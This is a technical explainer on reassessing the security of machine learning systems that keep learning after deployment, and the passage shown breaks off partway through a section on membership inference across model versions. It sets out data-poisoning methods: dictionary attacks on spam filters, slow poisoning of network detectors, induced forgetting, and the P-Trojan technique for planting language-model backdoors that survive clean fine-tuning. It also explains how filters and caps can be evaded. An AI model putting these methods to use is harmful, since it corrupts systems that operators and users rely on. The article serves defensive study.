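# Security reassessment of machine learning systems that keep learning after deployment

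## How deployed models are updated, and what a security assessment covers

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure fits to data. Some operators train a model once and leave its parameters fixed. Others keep training it after deployment, often on data from their users, and release a new version weekly, nightly or several times a day. A security test of an earlier version may then be poor evidence about the current one.

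In August 2022 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a blog post titled *Introducing our new machine learning security principles*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*, the NCSC wrote in it that operators who use continual learning must reassess security each time they produce a new model version, which could be several times a day. UKAuthority, a trade news site, reported that this pace applies to "some applications". That qualifier matters because a few systems change every minute, while most large language models hardly change at all between releases.

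Here, a model version means one fixed set of parameters and the settings the operator uses to serve it, as deployed at a given time. An update is any change that replaces one version with another.

### What counts as continual learning

NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), the guidance that accompanied the post, defines continual learning from a security point of view as any case where data collected during operation affects the model's behaviour, whatever the technique. The NCSC's example is adding a data point to a k-nearest-neighbour model already in use.

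A k-nearest-neighbours model stores labelled examples and gives a new input the most common label among the k examples closest to it. Suppose k is 3, and the stored examples nearest to a file are, in order of distance, malicious, harmless and harmless. The model allows the file. If someone then adds an example labelled "malicious" that is slightly closer to the file than the third example, it replaces the third example in the vote. Two of the three nearest examples are now malicious, so the model blocks the file, even though no training job ran and nobody announced a release.

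The revised edition, NCSC's *Machine learning principles* (May 2024), keeps the definition but drops the example, which was useful because it showed how broad the definition is. A chatbot that saves notes about its users and uses them later also fits the definition, even if its parameters never change.

### The update loop

In most retraining cycles, the operator collects data from the deployed system, filters and labels it, trains the model on it, tests and deploys the updated model, and then starts again with data from the new version.

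*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keeps a recommendation system updated. The system collects data through two streams. One logs user actions, such as clicking or liking an item, and the other logs features, the facts about the user and item that the model had when it made its recommendation. A joining program matches actions to features by a key unique to each request. Because some actions arrive late (a user may buy something days after seeing it), the program keeps unmatched features on disk until the action arrives.

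Users label the training data, mostly without knowing it, because the system treats a click as a positive example and an ignored item as a negative one. Negatives vastly outnumber positives, so the system discards many of them and later corrects the model's predictions for the distortion this causes. Monolith also filters out users and items that appear only a few times, but it does this to save memory, not for security. For security filtering, NCSC suggests checks such as hateful-word detection for text or average pixel values for images. It also recommends that people regularly review the rejected data and the filters, since adversaries may find ways around them.

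Training and testing are easiest to see in a system that updates more slowly. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) presents LEAP, a tool that predicts how fast a computing job will run on different hardware and places the job accordingly. Every night, LEAP's operators retrain it on the last 30 days of records, about 750,000 job attempts, holding back the most recent day to measure accuracy on data the model has not seen. The training run saves the finished model to a file that nobody can alter, then moves a pointer so that the production system loads the new file. The operators keep old files for a limited period, so if they find a fault in that time they can return to an earlier version, called a rollback.

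An operator can require a new version to pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before it goes into service. NCSC recommends an automatic gate on performance, and suggests running the updated model beside the old one in an isolated environment, or giving it to a small group of users first. Monolith's online mode leaves little opportunity for these checks, because its training servers send new parameters to the servers that answer users, where they take effect at once.

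Every version of a model helps produce the training data for the next. The measured speed of each job that LEAP places goes into the table used to train the next night's model, and a recommender's users can click only on what the current version shows them. Anyone who can influence what a version's users do also helps produce that data.

### Kinds of updating

In online learning, the model changes after each observation or small batch. Periodic retraining produces a distinct version on a schedule or in response to a trigger. *What are the Machine Learning best practices reported by practitioners* (2023) found that programmers on question-and-answer sites recommend online learning when a model must change with every user interaction.

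Retraining a model when its measured error rises, instead of at regular intervals, can save a good deal of work. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) found that this gave a better balance between the number of retrainings and the size of the errors in a simulation where the model's accuracy decayed over time. The size of the gain may differ in real systems.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, whenever that training happens. It takes far less compute than training a new model, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material overwrites what the model learned earlier. One common remedy, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small language model that learns from its users' reactions, notes that LoRA causes less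 forgetting than full fine-tuning, but the model also learns less.

Stored memory does not change the model's parameters. The product saves text in a database and puts pieces of it into the model's input when they seem relevant. Retrieval-augmented generation does the same with outside documents, such as web pages that a chatbot has just found in a search. With either method, the model's answers may change considerably, but comparing its parameters before and after would show no difference.

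### Why operators retrain, and how often

Deployed models are usually updated because of drift, which means that the data they receive in service move away from the data they were trained on. In recommendation, Liu and colleagues observe that a user's interests can shift from one minute to the next. In manufacturing, the data change with the product range. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, used Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. Each new configuration required an update, but the earlier ones stayed in production and still needed good predictions. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives he tried.

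Security is one reason to retrain a deployed model, so freezing it is not a safe default. Spammers reword their messages once a filter starts catching them, and a filter that never changes gives them as much time as they need to find wording that gets past it. NCSC likewise describes continual learning as a way to fix errors as they appear and to present attackers with a "moving target".

The cost of training and of replacing the old model is a reason to retrain less often. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats each retraining as a decision under uncertainty. Its method forecasts how well the current model and its possible replacement will perform, then weighs the cost of the likely mistakes against the cost of retraining. Retraining intervals vary widely between businesses. LEAP retrains nightly. In retail demand forecasting, *On the retraining frequency of global models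 in retail demand forecasting* (2025) reports that weekly retraining is usual and daily retraining is uncommon, even where sales data arrive daily.

Monolith, ByteDance's recommendation system, is an extreme example of frequent updating. Most of its parameters are "sparse", meaning that each user or item has its own block of numbers and only a few blocks change in any short period. The system sends the changed blocks to the live servers about every minute. The remaining "dense" parameters, which all predictions share, change slowly, so ByteDance replaces them once a day, when traffic is low. Exactly one transfer a minute would produce 1,440 model versions a day. The training servers save a complete copy of their state only once a day, so those copies would preserve very few of the versions that served users.

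Liu and colleagues tested how much such fast updates help by simulating online training on a public dataset of ad clicks, using five days of data for initial training and two days as a live stream. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one.

| Interval between updates | AUC with online training | AUC without |
|---|---|---|
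| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the gain came from shortening the interval to one hour, and halving it again added 0.02 points. Online training had a much larger benefit over batch training on a live advertising model, between 14% and 18% on each of seven days, but that experiment did not compare different online intervals. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible. Their figures strongly support frequent updating but give much weaker support for updating every minute, which matters if a longer interval would leave time for a security test.

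### Language models in late 2026

Language models mostly do not keep learning after deployment. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported in January 2026 that a frontier model's parameters are frozen once it is deployed, and that what looks like memory is a separate database. In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complained in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that AI companies were throwing away their most valuable data, because only deployment reveals what people use a model for and where it tends to fail. The main published exception is the coding tool Cursor. Its developers Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they ship a retrained model as often as every five hours.

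Research systems went further during the year. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the operator deploys a model, collects records of its interactions, trains the model's parameters on lessons from those records, and deploys it again. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that updates a model's parameters behind an ordinary chat interface. On their test task, what the model learned this way carried over better to later scenarios, with less forgetting, than when the same experience was left in its input. They tested only one task, in a setting very different from a product with millions of users.

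Besides forgetting, trust is also an obstacle to continual learning. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM engineer, said in an interview for IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust present systems because their parameters stay fixed, and that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning is the loss of certification. A released model has a benchmark report, a review by testers who play the attacker, integration tests and perhaps an outside sign-off. These all apply to one exact set of parameters, so the operator loses the certification when the parameters change.

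### The main attacks

A system's attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can influence it or extract information from it. Some attacks work through the inputs to a finished model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make the model err. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them.

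Other attacks target the training process. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training data to make the model behave as the attacker wants. Users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay did a crude version of this in 2016. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss a backdoor because their inputs rarely contain the trigger.

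Attackers can also use a model's outputs to steal the model or information about its training data. In model extraction, they query the model repeatedly to build a copy. In model inversion, they try to reconstruct the training data, while in membership inference they try only to work out whether a given record was in that data. Availability attacks degrade a system until it is useless, through its training data or its inputs.

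An ordinary user of a frozen model can supply inputs and see outputs. If the model keeps learning from user data, that user can also influence its training.

### What an assessment contains

The NCSC says its guidance is not a checklist, and the guidance contains no single standard list. Nigel Cannings, founder of the software company Intelligent Voice, told Tech Monitor that the principles were "vague" and needed more detail. Together, the principles still describe a recognisable procedure.

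A security assessment begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can access. NCSC ranks an attacker's knowledge on a scale from "open box", with complete information about the model, to "closed box", where the attacker can only send queries and see the decisions. For a system that keeps learning, the threat model must also state whose data reach the training set, because vetted employees and anonymous members of the public pose very different risks.

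Testers then attack the model within those limits and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. If 40 out of 2,000 attempts succeed, the rate is 2%. This rate applies only to the version tested and the attacks tried. Testers cannot try every possible input, because there may be billions.

Data and supply-chain checks cover what went into the model, including who supplied the data and who has changed them since. NCSC recommends version control, because legitimate changes to a dataset can otherwise hide malicious ones. It also recommends digital signatures or hashes, which reveal whether anyone has altered a file. Models downloaded from public collections need to be scanned for malicious code. Much of this work has to be repeated at every retraining, because each one brings in new data.

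In privacy tests, testers assess what an outsider could learn about the people whose data the operator has collected. They attempt membership inference and data extraction, and check that the operator has anonymised the data. They should also look at how much detail the model returns, since a confidence score to several decimal places gives an attacker more information than a plain yes or no.

A security assessment must end in a decision by someone accountable for the risk. That person weighs the test results against the harm a failure would cause, then releases the new version, releases it with restrictions such as a query limit, or keeps the old version running.

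Reassessment means repeating the security assessment for a new version. Monitoring, by contrast, covers the version already in service, using logs of queries and alerts for unusual behaviour. The NCSC suggests that the system request a human check when a tracked measure of the updated model differs from the value recorded for the original or previous version by more than a set amount.

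## How attackers poison a system that learns from its users

When an operator trains on a user's input, that user gains a small influence on how the next version treats everyone else. The NCSC calls this outside influence "a double-edged sword" because it can keep a model accurate and secure or damage it. A malicious user spoils only one copy of the model if each phone trains its own, but if the operator trains a central model on everybody's data, every user gets the result.

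The standard example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users got to post offensive messages in 2016. The NCSC lists Tay among systems that learned from unmonitored conversations with users and took in malicious training data. The attack was easy to notice because Tay's users wanted a visible result. Most of the attacks below are harder to notice, and many work only while they go undetected.

### Which parts of the loop an attacker can reach

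Attackers can add to the training data without breaking into anything. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes this in terms of computer permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission and so cannot change existing records, but does have "append" permission, because anyone who can send data to the service can add new records.

Attackers can also influence the labels. ByteDance's recommendation system learns from clicks, so a group of accounts that all click on one video are labelling it. LEAP, the job-placement tool, learns from measured running times, so a user who deliberately made jobs run slowly on one type of machine would make the next night's model less likely to choose that type.

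Ratings of a chatbot's answers are also labels if the operator trains the model to favour answers that people liked. An attacker can ask leading questions until the model gives a false answer and then approve it, without writing any of the training text. Few users rate answers, so each rating has more influence. Suppose honest users rate 1% of their conversations, while an attacker who accounts for 0.1% of all conversations rates every one. Out of 100,000 conversations, honest users supply 999 ratings and the attacker supplies 100, about 9% of the total.

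Training jobs and stored models are harder to reach, because an outsider needs stolen credentials, a dishonest employee or a flaw in the software. But an attacker who gets in can do more. Someone who controls a training job can change the training objective as well as the data, and someone who can choose which file the live servers load can replace the model without poisoning any data. Access controls and digital signatures protect these parts much as they protect other software, but they don't stop malicious clicks from genuine accounts.

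### A detector that an attacker can drag

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and rejects anything too far from them. For a very simple detector, we can calculate exactly how much an attacker can gain just by adding data.

This detector works on a straight line. It has a centre c and a radius r, and it accepts any point x within r of c. After accepting x, it moves the centre towards x, to c + η(x − c), where η (eta) is a small step size such as 0.01. Rejected points do not move the centre. Honest points all lie at 0, and the centre starts there. A share ν (nu) of the incoming points comes from an attacker, who wants the detector to accept a point beyond r.

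The attacker does best by putting every point exactly on the boundary, at c + r. The detector accepts points there, and no other acceptable point would move the centre further. Kloft and Laskov analyse the same attack in many dimensions, where the attacker uses the boundary point on the line from the centre to the item they want accepted.

Each attack point moves the centre forward by ηr, and each honest point pulls it back by ηc. The average move per point is therefore η[νr − (1 − ν)c]. The centre settles where this average is zero, at c = νr/(1 − ν).

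| Attacker's share of the data | Where the centre settles | Farthest point then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010r | 1.010r |
| 5% | 0.053r | 1.053r |
| 20% | 0.25r | 1.25r |
| 33.3% | 0.5r | 1.5r |
| 50% | r | 2r |

With 5% of the data, the attacker can move the centre by about a twentieth of a radius, which is probably useless unless the malicious item was already close to the boundary. The attacker needs a third of all the data to get an item through at 1.5r. At 50%, the centre settles at r, which leaves the honest points on the boundary. A short run of attack points then moves the centre past r, and the detector starts rejecting honest points, so they no longer pull the centre back. From then on, the attacker can move it any distance in steps of ηr.

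The step size η does not affect the centre's final position, so a smaller step only slows the attack. With a 5% share, the centre covers half the distance to that position in about 73 points when η is 0.01 and about 730 when η is 0.001.

The result assumes that the attacker knows c at every moment, that the attacker's share never changes, and that η is small enough for random runs of attack points to average out. Kloft and Laskov point out that an attacker can estimate c by watching the same traffic the detector learns from. The least realistic assumption is that all honest points lie at 0. Real data are spread out, so as the centre moves, the detector begins to reject honest points on the far side before c reaches r. Those points pull hardest against the attack, so once they are rejected, the attacker can break free with less than half the data.

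Kloft and Laskov also consider an attacker who controls everything the detector receives. The difficulty of this attack depends heavily on how much past data the detector keeps. A detector that averages all the data it has ever seen becomes harder to move as data accumulates. If it has radius r and starts with n honest points, the first attack point shifts its centre by about r/n and each later one shifts it by less, so the number of attack points needed grows exponentially with the distance. A detector that keeps only n points may shift by r/n every time. For n = 1,000, moving the centre five radii takes 5,000 attack points with the fixed memory and roughly 147,000 with the unlimited one.

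Unlimited memory is safer, but it makes the detector slow to follow honest changes in the data, and following those changes is the reason for updating it. Kloft and Laskov therefore look for protection outside the learning rule. In one version of their analysis, the attacker controls only a limited share of the traffic. In another, the attack must not push the false positive rate (the share of honest data the detector rejects) above a set level, since an operator would notice. Under constraints like these, they derive a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain. The results of their experiments on real web traffic and real exploits came close to the predicted limits.

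### Poisoning a spam filter

An attacker who supplies 1% of the training data has almost no effect on the toy detector, but can make a real spam filter useless. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail its staff receive.

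The attacker also faced two restrictions. They could write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and the filter always learned the attack emails as spam. That label was correct, and a careful person labelling every message by hand would have chosen it too.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1, based on how common the word is in spam compared with legitimate mail. Before some smoothing, the score is

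share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it).

A spam filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages gives a score of 0 to a word that appears in ten legitimate messages and no spam. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, it will appear in 2.0% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score will rise to 0.91. The same attack has much less effect on a common word. It would raise the score of a word that started in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages from 0.09 to 0.23. The filter combines the scores of a message's most indicative words to classify it as legitimate, unsure or spam.

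An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can send spam containing an entire dictionary. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. In a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails (1%) made SpamBayes so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. The spammer benefits when users give up on the filter because they then see all the spam.

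The 1% figure makes the attack look much more surprising than it is, because attack emails that contain a dictionary are very long. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 emails from the Usenet version of the attack, about 2% of the messages, contained 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. The attacker therefore supplied about 86% of the words. SpamBayes learns from words, so this share is a better measure of the attacker's influence than the share of messages.

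Their focused attack is harder to notice because it can block a single legitimate message without affecting the user's other mail. The attacker picks a message the user should miss, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, and sends spam containing words likely to appear in it. The researchers tested this on 20 target messages, adding 300 attack emails to a 5,000-message inbox. When the attacker guessed only 30% of a target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

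Nelson and colleagues did not test attack emails labelled as legitimate, but expected them to be more powerful because such emails could put spam directly into the inbox. A filter that learns from a "not spam" button lets attackers supply such labels. A spammer with enough accounts on the service could email those accounts and mark every message as legitimate.

### Poisoning slowly

A large change in the training data may alert the operator. An attacker who has time can spread the change over many retrainings, so the data for each one looks normal compared with the last.

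*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied the poisoning of a detector that watches traffic across a computer network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that account for most of the ordinary variation in traffic, and it raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them. An attacker who plans to flood one route can add harmless-looking traffic to it during the training period. Traffic on that route then appears to vary a lot, so PCA treats large swings there as ordinary.

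In related experiments on the same type of detector, the detector missed 4% of attacks before the poisoning. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker increased the volume by only 5% each week, after three weeks an attack had a 50% chance of going undetected. Letting PCA keep more patterns, the obvious fix, did not help.

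The slow version of the attack works because the detector's baseline shifts with it. By the third week, the operator is comparing traffic with a week that the attacker has already altered. Any test that each small step can pass on its own has the same weakness. Comparing against a trusted early version of the detector would reveal more, but it would also flag legitimate changes in traffic.

### Whether the poison survives clean updates

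An attacker who has to keep supplying bad data keeps risking discovery, so poisoning the system once with a lasting effect would be much better for the attacker. Whether this works depends on the attack's persistence, which is how often it still succeeds after k further updates on clean data. A(k) denotes this success rate, and A(0) is the rate just after the poisoning.

In the toy detector, how long the damage lasts depends on how far the attacker moved the centre. If the centre has moved less than r when the attacker stops, each honest point multiplies the displacement by 1 − η. With η at 0.01, the displacement halves after 69 honest points. If the centre has moved more than r, the detector rejects every honest point, so no amount of clean data will move it back.

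Backdoors in neural networks can also fade or last. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in three small language models whose task was to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. When the trigger appeared, a backdoored model replied that it could not answer. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would, first with more data from the same task and then with programming and maths problems mixed with some of the sentiment data.

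The researchers compared several ways of planting the backdoor. The simplest used a fixed trigger made of rare tokens (the pieces of text a language model works with). Another used a trigger chosen to work as strongly as possible at release. Their own method, P-Trojan, used a trigger chosen to survive later training. The table gives attack success rates for the two larger models.

| Model and trigger | At release | After clean data from the same task | After programming and maths |
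|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fixed trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chosen for strength | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, fixed trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, chosen for strength | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two triggers can therefore both work perfectly at release, but two updates later one can be nearly useless while the other still works perfectly. Testing the released model would not reveal this difference.

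Each training step moves a model's parameters in the direction that reduces the error on the current data. For most triggers, the direction that improves ordinary answers has little in common with the direction that strengthens the backdoor, so ordinary training gradually overwrites it. Cui and colleagues designed P-Trojan to search for triggers where the two directions are similar. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the fixed trigger scored 0.20 in one test and P-Trojan scored 0.60. After clean fine-tuning, the fixed trigger's success rate had fallen from 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan still worked every time.

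Operators normally try to stop a model from forgetting its old tasks, but whatever protects an old task may also protect a backdoor tied to it. When Cui and colleagues left the sentiment data out of the second round, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy on sentiment also fell, to 81%. Mixing the old data back in raised accuracy to 88% and restored the backdoor's success rate to 100%. Freezing part of the model preserved both the accuracy and the backdoor, but the model then solved fewer than 10% of the programming problems, compared with about 46% otherwise.

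Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, explain how each common remedy for forgetting can preserve a backdoor. Regularisation, which discourages changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, also discourages changes to parameters that carry a backdoor. Replay, which mixes stored old examples into new training, repeatedly shows the model any poisoned examples in the store. Some systems give each task its own small module and freeze it afterwards, so later training cannot remove a backdoor the module has learned.

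Poisoning can also survive longer sequences of updates. *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. The models learned 20 to 35 tasks in a row, each adding two new classes, and the attacker could interfere only during the first task. After the last task, the paper's new attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time in all the main comparisons. Accuracy on clean data mostly stayed within about two percentage points of an unpoisoned model's.

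Older attacks did far worse. On a 35-task dataset, eight attacks designed for models that are trained only once succeeded about 3% of the time when the model had to choose among all 70 classes. They finished with success rates of 50% to 55% when the model knew which task an item belonged to, but it then had only two labels to choose from, so guessing would have put about half the items in the attacker's class. P-Trojan, which Li and colleagues adapted for comparison, fell to between 58% and 68% in the 70-class test, so a backdoor built to persist in one kind of system may not persist in another.

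Ratios can also mislead, so an assessor needs the success rate itself. Cui and colleagues report persistence as the attack's success rate after release, A(k), divided by its success rate at release, A(0). On this measure, an attack that works half the time both at release and afterwards scores 100%, the same as one that always works. One of their comparison methods scored between 98% and 100% on the two larger models, although it succeeded in only about half of attempts.

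None of this shows that an ordinary user could plant a lasting backdoor. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the model before releasing it publicly, and Li and colleagues let the attacker control the entire training process for the first task. These are realistic risks for an operator who builds on a downloaded model or whose training system has been compromised, but an ordinary user who can only click, type and rate has much less control. The language models were also small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and went through only two rounds of updates. In *Continual Backdoor Training in IoT/CPS*, Salish and Kuniyilh S (2026) claim that continual learning amplifies backdoors in industrial sensor systems, but they did not measure how often their attack succeeded after later clean updates.

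How long poisoning lasts also depends on how the operator retrains the model. A fine-tuned version starts from the previous version's parameters, including any changes the poisoning made to them. If the operator instead trains each version from scratch on the last 30 days of data, a poisoned record drops out of the training set after 30 days. Even then, some influence can remain through the data that users produced with the poisoned version.

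### Making a model forget

An attacker may want to remove a behaviour rather than add one. If a malware detector forgets an old family of malware, criminals can use that family again. Retraining sometimes causes this kind of forgetting by accident, and NCSC warns that an attacker could cause it deliberately. In either case, the system may lose safety behaviour.

*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) compares six earlier poisoning attacks. Four needed access to the data of several tasks, and four needed access to the model. The attacker in the paper's own study supplies the data for one task, knows nothing about the others and never sees the model.

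The attacker simply applies a standard image distortion, such as blurring, and leaves all the labels correct. In one version, the attacker distorts every image in the task in the same way. In another, called "bait", the attacker distorts only the images in half the classes. The model can then use the distortion to tell classes apart, and may learn less about what the pictures show.

Pawlak and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The model learned two classes at a time, in five tasks, and kept no old images. The researchers poisoned the third task. With Learning without Forgetting, a common method for limiting forgetting, a model trained on clean data finished with 62.3% accuracy on the classes learned before the third task and 63.9% on those learned after it. With bait, these figures fell to 43.8% and 50.2%, even though the attacker had not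 tampered with any of those classes.

The researchers also put the same poisoned images into a model that trained on all ten classes at once. Its accuracy on the unpoisoned classes changed by less than half a percentage point. When a model trains on clean and distorted data together, the clean examples preserve its other knowledge, whereas a model that learns in steps spends a whole step training only on the attacker's data. Updating in small batches creates this weakness because an attacker who could never supply half of a large dataset may be able to supply all of a small one.

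The operator may not notice the poisoning. Operators commonly set aside some of the new data and check the updated model's accuracy on it. But if an attacker has distorted the new data, the test images carry the same distortion, and the model does reasonably well on them. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy was much lower on clean images of the same classes, but an operator who had kept no old data would have no clean images to test with.

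The attacker needs to distort nearly all of the targeted data, since distorting 80% of the images in the chosen classes did much less damage than distorting 100%. Very mild distortion had almost no effect beyond the poisoned task. A model that stores and replays old examples resists the attack fairly well if the stored examples are clean.

### Filtering the data

The most direct defence is to remove bad data before training. Simple filters catch simple attacks but can miss subtle ones completely. For example, NCSC suggests checking the average pixel value of images. This would reveal pictures that someone had made much darker, but probably not blurred ones, because blurring leaves the average almost unchanged.

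A better filter would measure how each item affects the model. Nelson and colleagues proposed one such defence, Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each email's effect on training and excludes those that do a lot of harm. They tested it on training sets of only 20 messages, which gives little indication of how much computation it would need at scale. For LEAP's 750,000 nightly records, even one extra training run per record would be infeasible. The defence is also likely to miss the focused attack, which targets one message that hasn't arrived yet, because the defender's test set is unlikely to contain anything similar.

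Other filters look for poisoned examples that resemble each other. Lin and colleagues split each class into two groups according to how the model represents the examples. They treat the tighter group as suspect, because a shared trigger tends to make the model represent examples similarly. To avoid throwing away good data, the filter keeps a whole class if it has fewer than ten examples, or if the smaller group makes up more than 35% of it, unless the class is unusually large. These rules are sensible for clean data, but an attacker can get past them by poisoning a very small class or a large part of an ordinary one. They also assume that most of each class is clean, which is not true in Pawlak and colleagues' attack.

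Pawlak and colleagues instead test the whole update. They measure how strongly the model's internal responses change in each layer during training on a new task, and compare this with the change during an early task they assume is clean. If the new change is too steep, they discard the update and return to the saved model. In a test where 8% of tasks were poisoned, this method caught 80% of the attacks that distorted every image and 60% of the bait attacks.

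The detector's overall accuracy was 92.3% for uniform attacks and 86.2% for bait. A detector that always answered "clean" would have scored 92%. These figures imply that out of 1,000 updates, 80 of them poisoned, the detector would catch 64 uniform attacks and wrongly stop about 61 clean updates. For bait, it would catch 48, miss 32 and wrongly stop about 106 clean updates. An operator with one update a week could review every alarm. With an update every hour, someone would have to investigate one or two false alarms a day, even at the lower false alarm rate.

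Checking inputs while the model is in service has a similar problem. Cui and colleagues tested an existing detector that looks for signs of a trigger in a model's internal activity. It caught 99% of the inputs with P-Trojan's trigger but also flagged 10% of ordinary ones. If one input in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million inputs would produce about 99 correct alarms and nearly 100,000 false ones.

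### Limiting what each source can contribute

Capping each source's contribution limits the damage without requiring the operator to recognise bad data. In the toy detector, if the attacker supplies at most 5% of the accepted points, the displacement is at most 0.053r, whatever those points look like. Kloft and Laskov's upper limit for an attacker with a restricted share of traffic is based on the same idea.

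A cap on each source's contributions works only if the operator can tell sources apart. A limit of ten ratings per account does little against someone with 50,000 accounts. Identity checks, fees and waiting periods for new accounts make the attack harder, but they also discourage honest users.

Operators also have to cap the right quantity. In the SpamBayes experiments, a cap of 2% of messages would have let through an attack that supplied 86% of the words. A cap on words per sender would have reduced the dictionary attack considerably, but would have had less effect on the focused attack, which can use much shorter messages. A cap also has to apply to each update, not just to the whole history, because a supplier who provides 1% of the data over a year can still provide all the data for one small update. Pawlak and colleagues' attacker exploits this possibility.

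Even when nobody is attacking, a strict cap throws away much of what the model could have learned about a subject if a small group of users generates most of the honest data on it.

### Training that resists bad data

Robust training is meant to reduce the influence of bad data that get through. Nelson and colleagues' second defence replaces the spam filter's fixed thresholds with ones set from the data. If an attack raises the score of every message, the boundary between spam and legitimate mail also rises. They report that one of their two defences significantly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack, and they describe the threshold defence mainly as a lesson in the strengths and limits of that approach. Rubinstein and colleagues also developed a defence for the network detector they attacked, but it is specific to detectors based on PCA.

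In continual learning, the natural equivalent is to restrict how much any single update can change the model. Blocking all changes would make the model immune to new poison but would also stop it from learning. Pawlak and colleagues tested a tighter restriction by strengthening the regularisation tenfold. Damage to classes learned after the bait attack shrank from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points, but damage to classes learned before it grew from 3.1 to 7.1. The stronger setting had helped the model remember those earlier classes, so there was more for the attack to damage.

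Stored clean examples are a more promising protection against induced forgetting, because the model keeps training on them alongside the bad data. Their value depends on how the operator chose them. If the store fills automatically from user data and an attacker gets a few backdoored examples into it, the model will train on those examples again at every later update.

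## What attackers learn by comparing versions

Retraining also helps attackers get information out of a model, because anyone who kept the old version's answers can compare them with the new version's. Both versions learned from nearly the same data, so much of the difference between their answers comes from the records the operator added or removed in between.

### Why two versions reveal more than one

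Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 100 employees, £40,000, and then publishes the new average, £40,200, after one person joins. Neither average alone reveals anyone's pay, but anyone who compares them can work out that the total rose from £4,000,000 to £4,060,200, so the newcomer earns £60,200.

*How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends this reasoning to larger updates. An attacker who has a single average can tell whether a particular record went into it only if each record contains far more measurements than the dataset has records. With the averages from before and after an update, the attacker can calculate the average of the new records alone, so the number of measurements only has to far exceed the number of new records. A dataset that hides a million people well may therefore still expose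 fifty people added in an update.

A classifier's confidence scores can give the same kind of information. The invented scores below show how confident two versions of a medical model are in the correct diagnosis for three patients.

| Patient | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, added in the update | 0.62 | 0.91 | +0.29 |
| B, never in the training data | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |
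| C, never in the training data, an easy case | 0.93 | 0.94 | +0.01 |

An attacker who sees only the new version would probably guess that it trained on C, which has the highest score. The change in scores between the old and new versions suggests that it trained on A instead.

To gain from comparing versions, an attacker needs the scores that each version outputs. Jagielski and colleagues prove that an attacker who sees only whether each version is right or wrong gains nothing from the old version under two conditions. The old version must do equally well on the new records and on similar unseen ones, and the new version must do better on the records it trained on than on unseen ones.

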